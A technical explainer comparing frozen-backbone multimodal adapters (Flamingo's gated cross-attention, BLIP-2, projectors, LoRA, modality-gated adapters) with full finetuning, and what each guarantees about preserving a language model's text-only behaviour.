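# Frozen-Backbone Multimodal Adapters versus Full Finetuning: What Each Preserves of the Original Model

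## What does it mean to freeze a language model or finetune it when adding images?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a very large body of text, attach a network that processes images, and train the combination on images paired with text. During that training, they can keep the language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, *frozen*, meaning unchanged. In *full finetuning*, all of those weights may change. In either case, the language model is the system's *backbone*.

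The backbone's abilities took a great deal of text and computing to produce, and a major reason to freeze it is that training on image captions can damage them. But a network that has never processed an image may have to change before it can use one well, which is the argument for finetuning.

### How the parts fit together

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table supplies a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design, does two things. Self-attention lets every position draw in information from the positions before it, in proportions that the layer computes afresh for each text. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their result to the position's running vector instead of replacing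 it, and after dozens of such updates the last vector carries what the model needs to predict the next token. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on vision-language models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise this probability on a huge collection of text. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers then train it on requests paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. They usually also train it on human preferences between answers. Most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from these later stages.

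The vision encoder is a separate pretrained network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. A common kind cuts the image into square patches, gives each patch a vector, and refines the vectors with self-attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches and represents each with 7,680 numbers. Many encoders are trained on captioned images to make the vectors of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

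These vectors have the wrong length for the backbone, and nothing in its text training gave them a meaning. Something has to translate. The plainest device is a *projector*, a small trained network that maps image features into the backbone's input space. For their assistant LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix that multiplies each image vector. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement in one line. An encoder E turns an image x into patch vectors, a projector P maps each of them, and the backbone f predicts an answer a from the mapped patches followed by the embedded question q:

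p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The backbone then processes the patches as if they were word embeddings, which works because its layers can operate on vectors that don't come from the embedding table. The model card *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, for an adapter of this design, gives typical sizes of 1,152 numbers per patch in the encoder and 6,144 in the backbone.

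Another approach inserts new layers into the backbone that give the text positions direct access to image features, without changing the token sequence. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares three open models, of which Llama 3.2 has such layers, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 take image features as extra tokens.

### How much of the backbone changes

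Each training step measures how badly the system predicted the right text, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. Freezing a weight means skipping that last move. The error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers, because a projector that feeds into them has no other way to learn. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder through a frozen language model this way in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, and called the system Frozen.

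The lightest option is to train only a projector. Lee and colleagues' projector has about 50 million parameters (weights), roughly 0.007 percent of the size of their largest backbone. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a bigger connector, a transformer with 188 million parameters. It condenses an image's 257 vectors into 32, which a linear layer then maps into the backbone's input space.

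New layers inside a frozen backbone add far more parameters. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *gated cross-attention layer*. A learned gate scales the layer's output and starts at zero, so before any training the extended model computes what the original did. In the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, the added layers contribute roughly another 100 billion. An "adapter" can therefore be very large, and a frozen backbone doesn't mean that little training took place.

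LoRA (low-rank adaptation) falls between freezing and finetuning. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 together hold about 131,000. Although W is unchanged, the layer now behaves as though its weights were W + BA, on text prompts as much as on images, unless someone switches the addition off. In the Hugging Face tutorial *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) suggest LoRA for cases where unfreezing everything makes training unstable.

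LLaVA reaches full finetuning in two stages. It first trains only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trains the matrix and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. Staged training is common, so a description of a system as having "started from a frozen language model" may refer only to the first stage. Preservation of the original model depends on whether any stage changed the backbone.

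Joint training goes further by mixing images and text from early in pretraining. No finished text-only model exists at the start, so there is no original model to preserve. The result can only be compared with an otherwise identical model trained on text alone, which someone would have to build.

Whether to train the vision encoder is a separate decision from whether to train the backbone, and the word "frozen" in a paper's title or a model's description does not show whether the encoder was trained. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of its first Llama models with vision, the company updated the encoder but deliberately left the language-model parameters unchanged. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta trained the encoder because doing so improved performance, especially at recognising text in images. LLaVA does the opposite, freezing the vision encoder and finetuning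 the language model.

| System | Backbone | Vision encoder | New part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | frozen | trained from scratch | linear map to input vectors | Tsimpoukelli and colleagues |
| Flamingo (2022) | frozen | frozen | resampler that condenses image features; gated cross-attention layers | Alayrac and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | frozen | frozen | condensing transformer and linear layer | Li and colleagues |
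| LLaVA (2023) | frozen, then trained | frozen | projection matrix | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) | frozen | trained | cross-attention layers | Meta |
| GLM-5.2 adapter (2026) | frozen | frozen | projector | Lee and colleagues |

### What there is to preserve

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A network's abilities share the same weights, so an update that improves captions can also harm algebra. Li and colleagues froze both pretrained networks in BLIP-2 to avoid this and to reduce computation. Developers who do train the backbone often use *text replay*, which mixes text-only examples into the multimodal training. Laurençon and colleagues advise drawing those examples from the language model's original training mixture. They also observed in 2024 that most vision-language models had not been evaluated on text-only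 benchmarks, so the size of the loss is unknown for many systems of that period.

"Original capabilities" can refer to several things. Factual knowledge, mathematics and programming are the easiest to test because the answers are mostly right or wrong. Instruction following includes skills such as keeping to a requested format. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues set out to extend this ability to images. Refusals are also learned behaviour, and could weaken without any change in knowledge scores. The strictest standard is that, for the same prompt, the model gives every possible next token the same probability as the original model did. Equal benchmark scores do not establish this, because two models can answer the same number of questions correctly but differ in which ones they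 get right.

People also confuse three different claims about a system. The first is that the weights are unchanged, which anyone can check by comparing the file with the original release. The second is that behaviour on text is unchanged. This claim concerns *text-only ability*, meaning performance on prompts with no image or other added input, and it depends on what the new modules do when there is no image to process. The third is that the model keeps its abilities when an image is present. It may not, since the backbone was not originally trained on image vectors. A model might solve an equation typed as text and fail on a photograph of the same equation, even if every backbone weight is unchanged. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when the first stage of projector training suppressed step-by-step reasoning in their frozen backbones. They restored it with reinforcement learning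 (training by reward) that again changed only the projector.

### The tests

Much of the evidence consists of scores on a few standard benchmarks. These contain only text:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations, mainly a test of knowledge.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- HumanEval: 164 short programming tasks in Python, scored by running the code.

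The rest require images:

- MMMU: college-level questions across 30 disciplines, which combine subject knowledge with reading a figure.
- MMMU-Pro: a harder version of MMMU with more answer options, on which random guessing scores about 12 percent where it scores 26 on MMMU.
- DocVQA: questions about images of documents.
- OCRBench: recognition and reading of text in images, handwriting included.
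- BLINK: fourteen tasks of visual perception, such as judging relative depth or matching points between pictures. Six of them use one image and eight use several.

Image benchmark scores partly reflect things other than sight. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, GLM-5.2 answered 42.3 percent of MMMU-Pro correctly without seeing any images, far above chance. Researchers can account for this with a *blind control*, in which they test the same model on the same questions with the images removed and treat the difference between the two scores as the contribution of the image. Without this control, an image score is hard to interpret, especially when the backbone is strong.

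### From Frozen to GLM-5.2

Frozen was a small experiment by later standards. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind took a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained an image encoder on about three million captioned pictures, and represented each picture with just two input vectors. They wanted to see whether in-context learning would carry over to images, not to get high scores. In 2022, Alayrac and colleagues, also at DeepMind, scaled the idea up with backbones of up to 70 billion parameters and training data that included some 43 million web pages, with the pictures kept in their places in the text.

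Salesforce released BLIP-2 in January 2023 and kept the backbone frozen, largely to make training affordable. In April, Liu and colleagues released LLaVA, whose backbone they finetuned on instruction data about images. A text-only GPT-4 had written the data from the images' captions and the coordinates of the objects in them. Feeding image features in as tokens spread quickly, and by 2024 Laurençon and colleagues could name a dozen models that did so. Finetuning also became common, and Lee and colleagues write that developers build most current systems by updating the encoder and the language model together. Meta went against this trend in September 2024 when it froze the backbone of Llama 3.2.

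Frozen adapters returned in 2026 because GLM-5.2, which was among the best openly available language models, could not take images as input. In *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, Baseten, whose researchers trained an adapter for the model, describes the challenge as adding vision without affecting text-only capabilities. Researchers had attributed the weak results of earlier frozen systems to the limited capacity of small projectors, but those systems had also used much smaller language models. Lee and colleagues could now see how a similarly small projector performed with a backbone of 743 billion parameters. Another project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, joins the same unmodified backbone to a different encoder, taken from Google's Gemma 4.

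## How do images reach a frozen language model?

Flamingo passes image features to its frozen backbone through new layers, while Frozen, BLIP-2 and the GLM-5.2 adapters add them to the input as extra vectors. The two methods differ in how much of the model's computation the new parameters can change.

### From a picture to 64 vectors

Suppose a prompt contains a photograph of a dog followed by the words "This is". Flamingo scales the photograph to 320 by 320 pixels and passes it through its vision encoder, a convolutional network with 435 million parameters. Alayrac and colleagues trained this encoder on captioned images beforehand and then froze it. The encoder outputs a grid of feature vectors for the regions of the picture, which Flamingo flattens into one sequence.

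The length of that sequence varies with the input, and a video produces a grid for every frame. A module called the Perceiver Resampler reduces the sequence to a fixed length. It starts from 64 learned vectors, called latent queries, which are the same for every image. In each of its six layers, attention compares every latent query with all the image features and adds a weighted average of those features to the query's vector. After the last layer, the 64 vectors describe this particular photograph. For video, Flamingo encodes frames separately and adds a learned code for each frame's time, and the Resampler still outputs 64 vectors.

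The Resampler has 194 million parameters, all trained from scratch. Alayrac and colleagues tested it in short training runs of their smallest model, with four worked examples in each prompt. They divided each result by the best published one, then averaged across five captioning and question-answering benchmarks, two of them on video. The standard Resampler scored 70.7, a smaller one 67.9 and a larger one 69.0. Replacing it with a plain transformer gave 66.7, and a simple feed-forward network gave 66.6. They did not repeat runs because they had seen little variation between runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

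### New layers between the frozen ones

In self-attention, each text position draws information from other positions in the same text. Cross-attention works the same way, except that the information comes from a different sequence, here the 64 image vectors. The text position supplies the *query*, and each image vector supplies a *key* and a *value*. For a text vector yᵢ and image vectors x₁ to x₆₄, the layer computes

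βᵢⱼ = exp(W_Q yᵢ · W_K xⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(W_Q yᵢ · W_K xₘ / √d)

CA(yᵢ, x) = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where d is the length of the query. The closer the match between the query and a key, the larger the weight β on that image vector's value. The weights sum to 1. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are new and trainable, so training can determine both what a text position retrieves from the image and the form in which it arrives. Each layer runs this calculation in several parallel copies, called heads, and combines the results.

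A feed-forward network follows the cross-attention. As Vo describes the block, each half has its own gate, a single learned number. Writing y for the text vectors and FF for the feed-forward network, the two updates are

y′ = y + tanh(α₁) · CA(y, x)

y″ = y′ + tanh(α₂) · FF(y′)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and maps 0 to 0. The next frozen layer receives y″ instead of y and processes it with its original weights. In the example, the vector at the word "is" contains information about the dog, and the frozen layers above can use it to predict the next word.

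In the largest Flamingo, most of the parameters in the inserted layers belong to feed-forward networks, which process the text vectors after the rest of the layer has retrieved the image information. The text vectors have 8,192 numbers and the feed-forward networks are four times as wide, so each inserted layer has about 537 million feed-forward weights. Over twelve layers, that makes 6.4 billion of the roughly 10 billion parameters added.

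### How the gate opens

Because α₁ and α₂ both start at 0, the new block at first returns y unchanged, a property called *identity at initialization*.

A branch multiplied by zero might seem unable to learn. The gradients show why it can. Let L be the training loss, g the gradient of L with respect to y′, and W any weight in the cross-attention branch. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂α₁ = (1 − tanh² α₁) · g · CA(y, x)

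∂L/∂W = tanh(α₁) · g · ∂CA(y, x)/∂W

with both lines summed over the text positions. At α₁ = 0 the factor in the first line is 1, so the gate receives the gradient g · CA(y, x), which is almost never exactly zero. The second line is zero because tanh(0) is zero. The first gradient therefore reaches only the gate. It pushes the gate up or down, depending on whether the branch's random output happens to lower or raise the loss. Once the gate has moved, the second line is no longer zero and the branch's weights begin to learn. The Resampler has to wait in the same way, since it affects the loss only through these branches.

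A small numerical example shows why the gate changes before the branch's weights. Let the output be x + αwx, where α is the gate and w is the branch's weight, and let the loss be half the squared error. Start with x = 1, w = 0.5, α = 0 and a target of 2. The output is 1, so the error is −1. The gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for α and −1 × 0 = 0 for w. With a step size of 0.1, α moves to 0.05 and w stays at 0.5. On the next step, the output is 1.025 and the error is −0.975, so the gradient for w is −0.975 × 0.05, or about −0.049, and w starts to change. If w had also started at zero, both gradients would have been zero and neither number would ever have changed. The branch's weights must therefore start at random values, with only the gate at zero.

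Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, had proposed such a gate for training very deep networks from scratch. In their simplest example, L layers share one weight w and one gate α, so an input x₀ becomes (1 + αw)ᴸ x₀. If α is fixed at 1 and w is near 1, a 32-layer network multiplies its input, and any small disturbance to it, by about four billion. The size of each training step must then shrink exponentially as layers are added. If α starts at 0, the multiplier starts at 1. The team used this gate to train fully connected networks with 10,000 layers.

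The gate also protects Flamingo's frozen layers, which work well on the kinds of vectors they received during text training and cannot adjust if randomly initialized new layers disturb those vectors. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gate, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became unstable. Captioning suffered most, with the score on COCO, a benchmark of captions for everyday photographs, falling from 86.5 to 78.4. Accuracy on video questions fell only from 36.3 to 35.9.

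Starting as the identity does not limit what the model computes after training. In the smallest Flamingo, the gates' absolute values rose quickly from near zero at every depth and tended to be larger in later layers. Alayrac and colleagues caution against reading much into the trend with depth, because the size of the branch's output before gating may also differ between layers. Tanh's upper limit of 1 does not cap an inserted layer's influence either, since a branch with large weights can change the text vectors a great deal even through a small gate.

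### Which image a word can use

A web page or a prompt with worked examples may contain several images. In Flamingo, each text position attends only to the most recent image before it, and a mask sets the attention weights for all other images to zero. If a page shows a dog, then a sentence, then a cat, then another sentence, the words of the second sentence can attend to the cat's 64 vectors but not the dog's. Words before the first image have no image to attend to.

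Information about the dog can still reach the second sentence indirectly. The words after the dog's picture carry some of that information, and later words can attend to them through the backbone's own self-attention. In-context learning with images depends on this path, because the model must relate a new picture to earlier pictures and their captions.

Letting each word attend directly to only one image improved results. When Alayrac and colleagues let each word attend directly to all previous images, the overall score dropped from 70.7 to 63.5. They suggest that the cross-attention then had no explicit way to distinguish the images. Numbering the images in the text, or adding a learned code for each image's position, was less robust than the one-image rule when the number of images differed between training and testing. With the rule, Flamingo trained on at most five images per web-page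 sequence but kept improving with up to 32 examples in a prompt.

A caption on a web page may appear above or below its image. During training, Alayrac and colleagues therefore tied the text to the next image instead of the previous one for a random half of the pages. The benefit was small. Always using the previous image scored 69.6, and always using the next one scored 70.4.

### How many layers to add

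Flamingo comes in three sizes, and the larger models have proportionally fewer new layers.

| Model | Backbone parameters | Backbone layers | Inserted layers | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-3B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 24, one before every layer | 1.4 billion |
| Flamingo-9B | 7 billion | 40 | 10, one before every fourth | 1.8 billion |
| Flamingo-80B | 70 billion | 80 | 12, one before every seventh | 10 billion |

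The number of added parameters equals the number in the backbone for the smallest model and is about a seventh of it for the largest. The parameter counts for the two smaller models include the Resampler.

Alayrac and colleagues tested how the spacing of the new layers affects the smallest model. Adding a new layer before every backbone layer gave the standard score of 70.7. Adding one before every second layer gave 68.2, one before every fourth gave 68.8, and a single one in the middle gave 59.8. The slightly higher score for every fourth layer than for every second is probably noise. Most of the benefit comes from adding new layers at several depths, and the further gain from adding one at every layer is modest. They spaced the new layers more widely in the larger models mainly because of memory limits, and did not repeat the comparison at 70 billion parameters.

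Two years later, Meta chose a similar spacing for Llama 3, placing image cross-attention layers after every fourth self-attention layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. For video, the model merges groups of 32 consecutive frames and adds more cross-attention layers before every fourth image layer.

The position of the new layers also matters. Alayrac and colleagues tested a design that stacks the new layers on top of the intact backbone. It scored 63.1 with slightly more parameters than the standard model. The frozen layers in that design never process image information, so they contribute only what they compute from the text. In the standard design, the frozen layers above each inserted layer process text and image information together.

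New layers inside the backbone can use self-attention instead of cross-attention. *IAA* (Inner-Adaptor Architecture, 2024) inserts trained self-attention layers that start as copies of frozen ones.

### Images as input vectors

The other route leaves the stack of layers alone. The simplest projector applies one matrix W and an offset b to each of the patch features v₁ to vₘ:

hⱼ = W vⱼ + b

Training adjusts only W and b, so that the frozen backbone, with weights θ, gives a higher probability to the correct answer a₁, …, aₙ to a question q. It minimises

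L(W, b) = −Σₗ log p_θ(aₗ | h₁, …, hₘ, q, a₁, …, aₗ₋₁)

With the vector sizes of the GLM-5.2 adapter, such a matrix has about 7 million weights.

The training data contain correct answers but no correct values for h. Nobody knows in advance which vector should stand for a patch of fur. The only available evidence is how a change in hⱼ would alter the probability of the right words, and that depends on every layer between the input and the prediction. The gradient for the projector is

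∂L/∂W = Σⱼ (∂L/∂hⱼ) vⱼᵀ

Computing the gradient ∂L/∂hⱼ requires the weights of every frozen layer, so a developer needs access to them even to train a small projector in front of the backbone. Flamingo has the same requirement because its lowest inserted layer sits before the backbone's first layer.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues described this procedure as a form of prefix tuning, a method that trains a few constant vectors to act as a prompt for a language model. In Frozen, the vectors instead depend on the image. A convolutional encoder summarises the image in one vector, and a linear map turns it into 8,192 numbers, split into two input vectors of 4,096. Two input vectors worked better than one or four. Since Frozen's encoder started from random weights, everything it learned about images came from gradients that passed through the language model. The backbone represents positions relative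 to one another, so a prompt can contain any number of images in any position, although each training example contained only one image followed by its caption.

Frozen could answer questions that required facts absent from its training captions. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it named the Wright brothers. The caption dataset had replaced names with general words such as "person", so this knowledge must have come from text pretraining. Frozen could also learn invented words. After five examples each of two categories with nonsense names such as "dax" and "blicket", it named a new picture correctly 58.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two would give 50 percent, and a blind control scored 45.3 percent. With five categories, Frozen did no better than chance.

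Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a version with the language model unfrozen, and another in which every training image was black. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, the results were:

| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Backbone finetuned | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Backbone frozen, images blacked out | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |

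The finetuned version did worse than the frozen version that had never seen a picture. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of caption data compared with the text used to train the original model. The last row also shows that pictures added only 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 with four, so most of Frozen's score came from what a language model can guess from the question. The experiment supports freezing when the multimodal data consist of three million short captions, but it provides little evidence about finetuning on larger and more varied data.

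### BLIP-2's trained intermediary

In BLIP-2, Li and colleagues placed more of the learning outside the language model. Like Flamingo's Resampler, their connector, the Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learned queries to collect information from the image features. It outputs about a tenth as many numbers as it receives. They initialised most of it from BERT, an earlier language model, and added new cross-attention layers to every other block.

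Training has two stages, and only the second uses the large language model. In the first stage, the Q-Former learns three tasks at once from 129 million captioned images. It learns to produce query vectors that are more similar to the image's own caption than to other captions, to judge whether an image and a text belong together, and to generate the caption. During caption generation, the text can draw on the queries but not on the image itself, so the queries must carry whatever information the caption requires. The second stage trains the Q-Former and the linear layer that follows it on the loss from the frozen language model's predictions, as Frozen did with its encoder.

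Skipping the first stage made zero-shot question answering substantially worse with both types of language model that Li and colleagues tried. With one of them, OPT, accuracy fell sharply as training went on. OPT's weights were frozen, so the deterioration must have been in the vectors the Q-Former supplied, although Li and colleagues call it catastrophic forgetting. A frozen backbone can therefore perform progressively worse on image prompts even though its own weights haven't changed.

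On VQAv2 without examples, the best BLIP-2 model scored 65.0 and the largest Flamingo 56.3, although BLIP-2 had 54 times fewer trainable parameters. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, Flamingo scored higher, 50.6 to 45.9. Li and colleagues think this is because Flamingo's 70-billion-parameter backbone holds more knowledge than BLIP-2's 11-billion-parameter one. These results do not show which route is better, because the two systems also differ in backbone, encoder and training data. The backbone alone had a large effect. With the same image encoder, BLIP-2 scored 63.0 on VQAv2 with an instruction-trained backbone and 52.6 with OPT, which had no instruction training, even though the OPT system was larger (7.8 billion parameters in total, against 4.1 billion).

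BLIP-2 did not improve when the prompt included worked examples, whereas the largest Flamingo model's VQAv2 score rose from 56.3 to 67.6 with 32 examples. Li and colleagues attribute this to BLIP-2's training data, which contained only one image-text pair per sample. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the Frozen model was also trained on single pairs and did improve with examples.

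### What the new parameters can change

With a frozen backbone and an input-side adapter, every answer is one that the original network would give to some sequence of input vectors. This constraint is loose because the adapter produces the vectors, which need not correspond to any words. Lee and colleagues found that their projector's outputs enter the backbone nearly at right angles to the vectors of text tokens and merge with them only over successive layers. Such inputs can cause behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely produce, such as the loss of step-by-step reasoning in the first stage of their training.

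Because only the adapter learns, researchers can also use this setup to study how image information fits into a language model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) trains a linear projector on LLaVA-style data while keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen throughout. Any correspondence between image features and the model's existing language features must therefore come from the projector.

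Image vectors in the input also compete with words for attention. In each head of the frozen self-attention, the weights over all positions sum to 1. If a share s of the weight falls on image positions, a text position receives

(1 − s) · (average over text) + s · (average over image)

where both averages are weighted. More attention to the image means less to the text. Before training, s is already above zero, so an untrained projector feeds noise into every answer about an image. Flamingo avoids both effects, because its cross-attention has separate weights and its gates start closed.

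Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter*, found a way to put a gate inside the frozen model's own attention. They attach a few learned vectors, called adaption prompts, to the upper layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. To add an image, they project its features to a single vector and add that vector to every prompt. The frozen attention matrices process words and prompts alike, but the weights for the two groups are normalised separately, and a learned gate γ scales the prompts' part:

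(average over text) + tanh(γ) · (average over prompts)

When the gate γ is 0, the text average is exactly what the original layer would compute. As the gate opens, the prompts add to that average without reducing its weight. The text-only version of this adapter trains 1.2 million parameters. The adapter is much less flexible than Flamingo because the frozen matrices still determine how a text position attends to the prompts.

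Flamingo's inserted layers can change more than either of these designs can. They have their own matrices for reading the image, and they directly alter the vectors at text positions, at up to 24 depths. Their feed-forward networks can also apply transformations that the original model did not contain, so the combined network can compute things that the backbone could not have computed from any input. But the 64 image vectors stay fixed as the text vectors pass through the layers, whereas in the input-side route the backbone's layers update the image vectors along with the text vectors.

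Some systems combine input vectors with changes inside the backbone. *MAGMA* (2021) feeds images in as Frozen does but also trains small feed-forward adapter layers within the language model. These layers process every word of a prompt even when it contains no image, while a projector is used only when there is an image.

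## What does freezing guarantee about text-only behaviour?

BLIP-2 and MAGMA both freeze the backbone, but only BLIP-2's backbone is guaranteed to compute the same thing as the original model when a prompt contains no image. The claim that such a system "preserves" its language model can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

Let f(x; θ) be the original model's output for an input x, where θ stands for its weights. Let F(x; θ, φ) be the extended model's output, where φ stands for the weights of the new modules and φ₀ for their values before training. The possible guarantees are:

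- *Unchanged weights*: θ has the same value after training as before.
- *Identity at initialization*: F(x; θ, φ₀) = f(x; θ).
- *Exact preservation*: F(x; θ, φ) = f(x; θ) for every value of φ, provided that x contains no image or other new kind of input.

Freezing guarantees only that the weights θ stay unchanged. F also depends on φ, so its outputs can still drift during training. Identity at initialization guarantees the original outputs only at φ₀, and training moves φ away from that value. To preserve text-only behaviour exactly, the design must ensure that φ has no effect on the outputs for text-only inputs.

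### How a frozen Flamingo can still change text

Each layer that Flamingo inserts adds two gated updates to the text vectors y: tanh(α₁) · CA(y, x) from cross-attention to the image vectors x, then tanh(α₂) · FF from a feed-forward network. If no image precedes a word, the mask blocks every image vector and the cross-attention has nothing to add. But the feed-forward network takes only the text vector as input, and its update remains:

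y″ = y + tanh(α₂) · FF(y)

This equals y for every input only while the gate α₂ is zero. Suppose training has moved the gate so that tanh(α₂) is 0.3, and that for some word the feed-forward network outputs 0.5 at a coordinate where y is 2. The next frozen layer still has its original weights, but it now receives 2.15 at that coordinate instead of 2.

Alayrac and colleagues describe a mask for the attention but no rule for skipping the feed-forward step. As published, Flamingo keeps the original language model's weights and matches its outputs at initialization, but does not guarantee exactly the same text-only behaviour after training. Training can adapt the feed-forward steps to text without images, because a sequence from a web page may have text before its first image. Such text also occurs in Flamingo's tests, where each prompt for open-ended tasks without worked image examples begins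 with two text-only examples before the image.

The change might help or harm performance on text. The equations establish only that it can happen, and finding its size takes a measurement.

### How Llama 3.2 Vision skips its added layers

Llama 3.2 Vision has inserted layers with the same two gates. Meta wrote that by not updating the language-model parameters, "we keep all the text-only capabilities intact", and called the vision models a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1. Flamingo's equations show that freezing the parameters is not enough to guarantee this. The software must also bypass the added layers when there is no image.

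The Llama 3.2 code in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has two ways of doing this. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. If no request in the batch has an image, vLLM skips the cross-attention layers entirely, and the text vectors go straight from one original layer to the next.

If some requests in the batch do have images, the added layers must run. The program then multiplies both updates by a number m, which is 1 for a request with an image and 0 for a request without one:

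y′ = y + tanh(α₁) · m · CA(y, x)

y″ = y′ + tanh(α₂) · m · FF(y′)

When m = 0, y″ equals y whatever the gates and weights are. Flamingo's published description has no m in the feed-forward update. Multiplying by zero is still a slightly weaker guarantee than skipping the added layer, because the layer runs and could fail numerically. If its output overflowed to infinity, multiplying by zero would give NaN instead of zero.

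The value of m applies to a whole request, so if a prompt has text before the picture, that text also goes through the feed-forward step. A text question late in a conversation that began with a photograph is not a text-only input, because the photograph is still part of the prompt. According to a comment in *modeling_llama3.py*, a copy of another implementation of the model, the text-only path should skip the cross-attention layers. The code identifies that path by checking for both new image features and features stored from earlier in the conversation.

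In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Extracting language model only*, a user called mariboo asked why the language part of the 90B vision model had 87.7 billion parameters instead of about 70 billion. The extra parameters are in 20 cross-attention layers spread among the 80 original ones, and removing them leaves the text model. A member of Meta's Llama team then explained that "drop-in" means that, without an image, users get the same results as from the 70-billion-parameter backbone, because both models share it. The explanation is incomplete because the results match only if the software also skips those 20 layers.

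Meta says it left the language model alone while training the adapter, but its announcement does not specify which weights the later rounds of finetuning changed. The team member's reply implies that the backbone stayed the same throughout, which anyone can check using the released weights. However, the embedding table has an extra entry, which Hugging Face's *Mllama*, the documentation for this model family, describes as a placeholder that marks where an image belongs. Comparing whole tables would therefore show a difference even if every original entry is the same.

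### Projectors and LoRA

A projector needs no bypass because, as in BLIP-2 and the GLM-5.2 adapters, it adds nothing between the backbone's layers and has nothing to process without an image. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) calls this "preservation by omission". A developer can still change the model's behaviour, for instance by altering the template that formats conversations or by storing the weights at lower precision.

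LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but doesn't exactly preserve text-only behaviour, because the term it adds, BAx, also applies to text. At rank 16, A projects the layer's input x onto 16 directions. In general, BAx is zero only if x has no component along any of them, which almost never happens.

However, as long as A and B remain separate from W, a server can apply them to requests with images and skip them for text-only requests, so the model processes text-only requests exactly as it originally did. Serving systems such as S-LoRA already swap adapters from one request to the next. If a developer merges BA into W and discards the original matrix, users can no longer recover the old behaviour by changing a setting.

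On text-only inputs, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Original weights unchanged | Same output before training | Same output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | yes | yes | yes |
| Flamingo, as published | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, added layers skipped | yes, on Meta's account | yes | yes, if the weights are unchanged |
| LoRA, always on | yes, if kept separate | yes | no |
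| LoRA, off when there is no image | yes | yes | yes |
| Full finetuning | no | yes | no |

### Adapters that run only on the new input

Projectors do not change the text path, but they add no trainable capacity inside the backbone. In September 2026, Tonmoy and colleagues added new capacity to every layer while preserving text-only behaviour exactly.

They used Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, an embedding model that turns a text, image or video into a single vector so that a search system can find items with similar vectors. A company may have stored vectors for a huge number of documents. Approximate preservation is of limited use to it, because if an update shifts the model's outputs slightly, new queries no longer match the stored vectors properly and the company has to recompute them all.

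To add sound, Tonmoy and colleagues used a frozen audio encoder and a connector with 16.4 million parameters, which writes 64 audio vectors into the backbone's input. They then attached a small adapter to each of the backbone's 28 layers:

A(h) = W_up σ(W_down LN(h))

Here h is a vector of 2,048 numbers that the frozen layer outputs, and LN rescales it to a standard range. W_down compresses the result to 384 numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to 2,048. A gate g decides whether the adapter runs:

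h ← h + A(h) if g(x) = 1

h ← h if g(x) = 0

For audio, g(x) is 1 when the input contains audio and 0 otherwise. This gate is a fixed rule for which inputs the adapter can change, whereas Flamingo's is a learned number that applies to every input. W_up also starts at zero, so before training the adapters have no effect on audio inputs either.

Tonmoy and colleagues call a set of adapters for one kind of input a pack. Their Proposition 1 states that if every pack's gate is closed for an input, the extended model performs the same operations as the original, on the same weights and in the same order, and so gives exactly the same output. This holds because the only changes to the original model are pieces of code attached to the layers' outputs. When the gate is closed, each piece of code returns the layer's output before any adapter operation starts, so no adapter weight or intermediate result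 enters the computation. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the adapter weights, so training them can't invalidate it.

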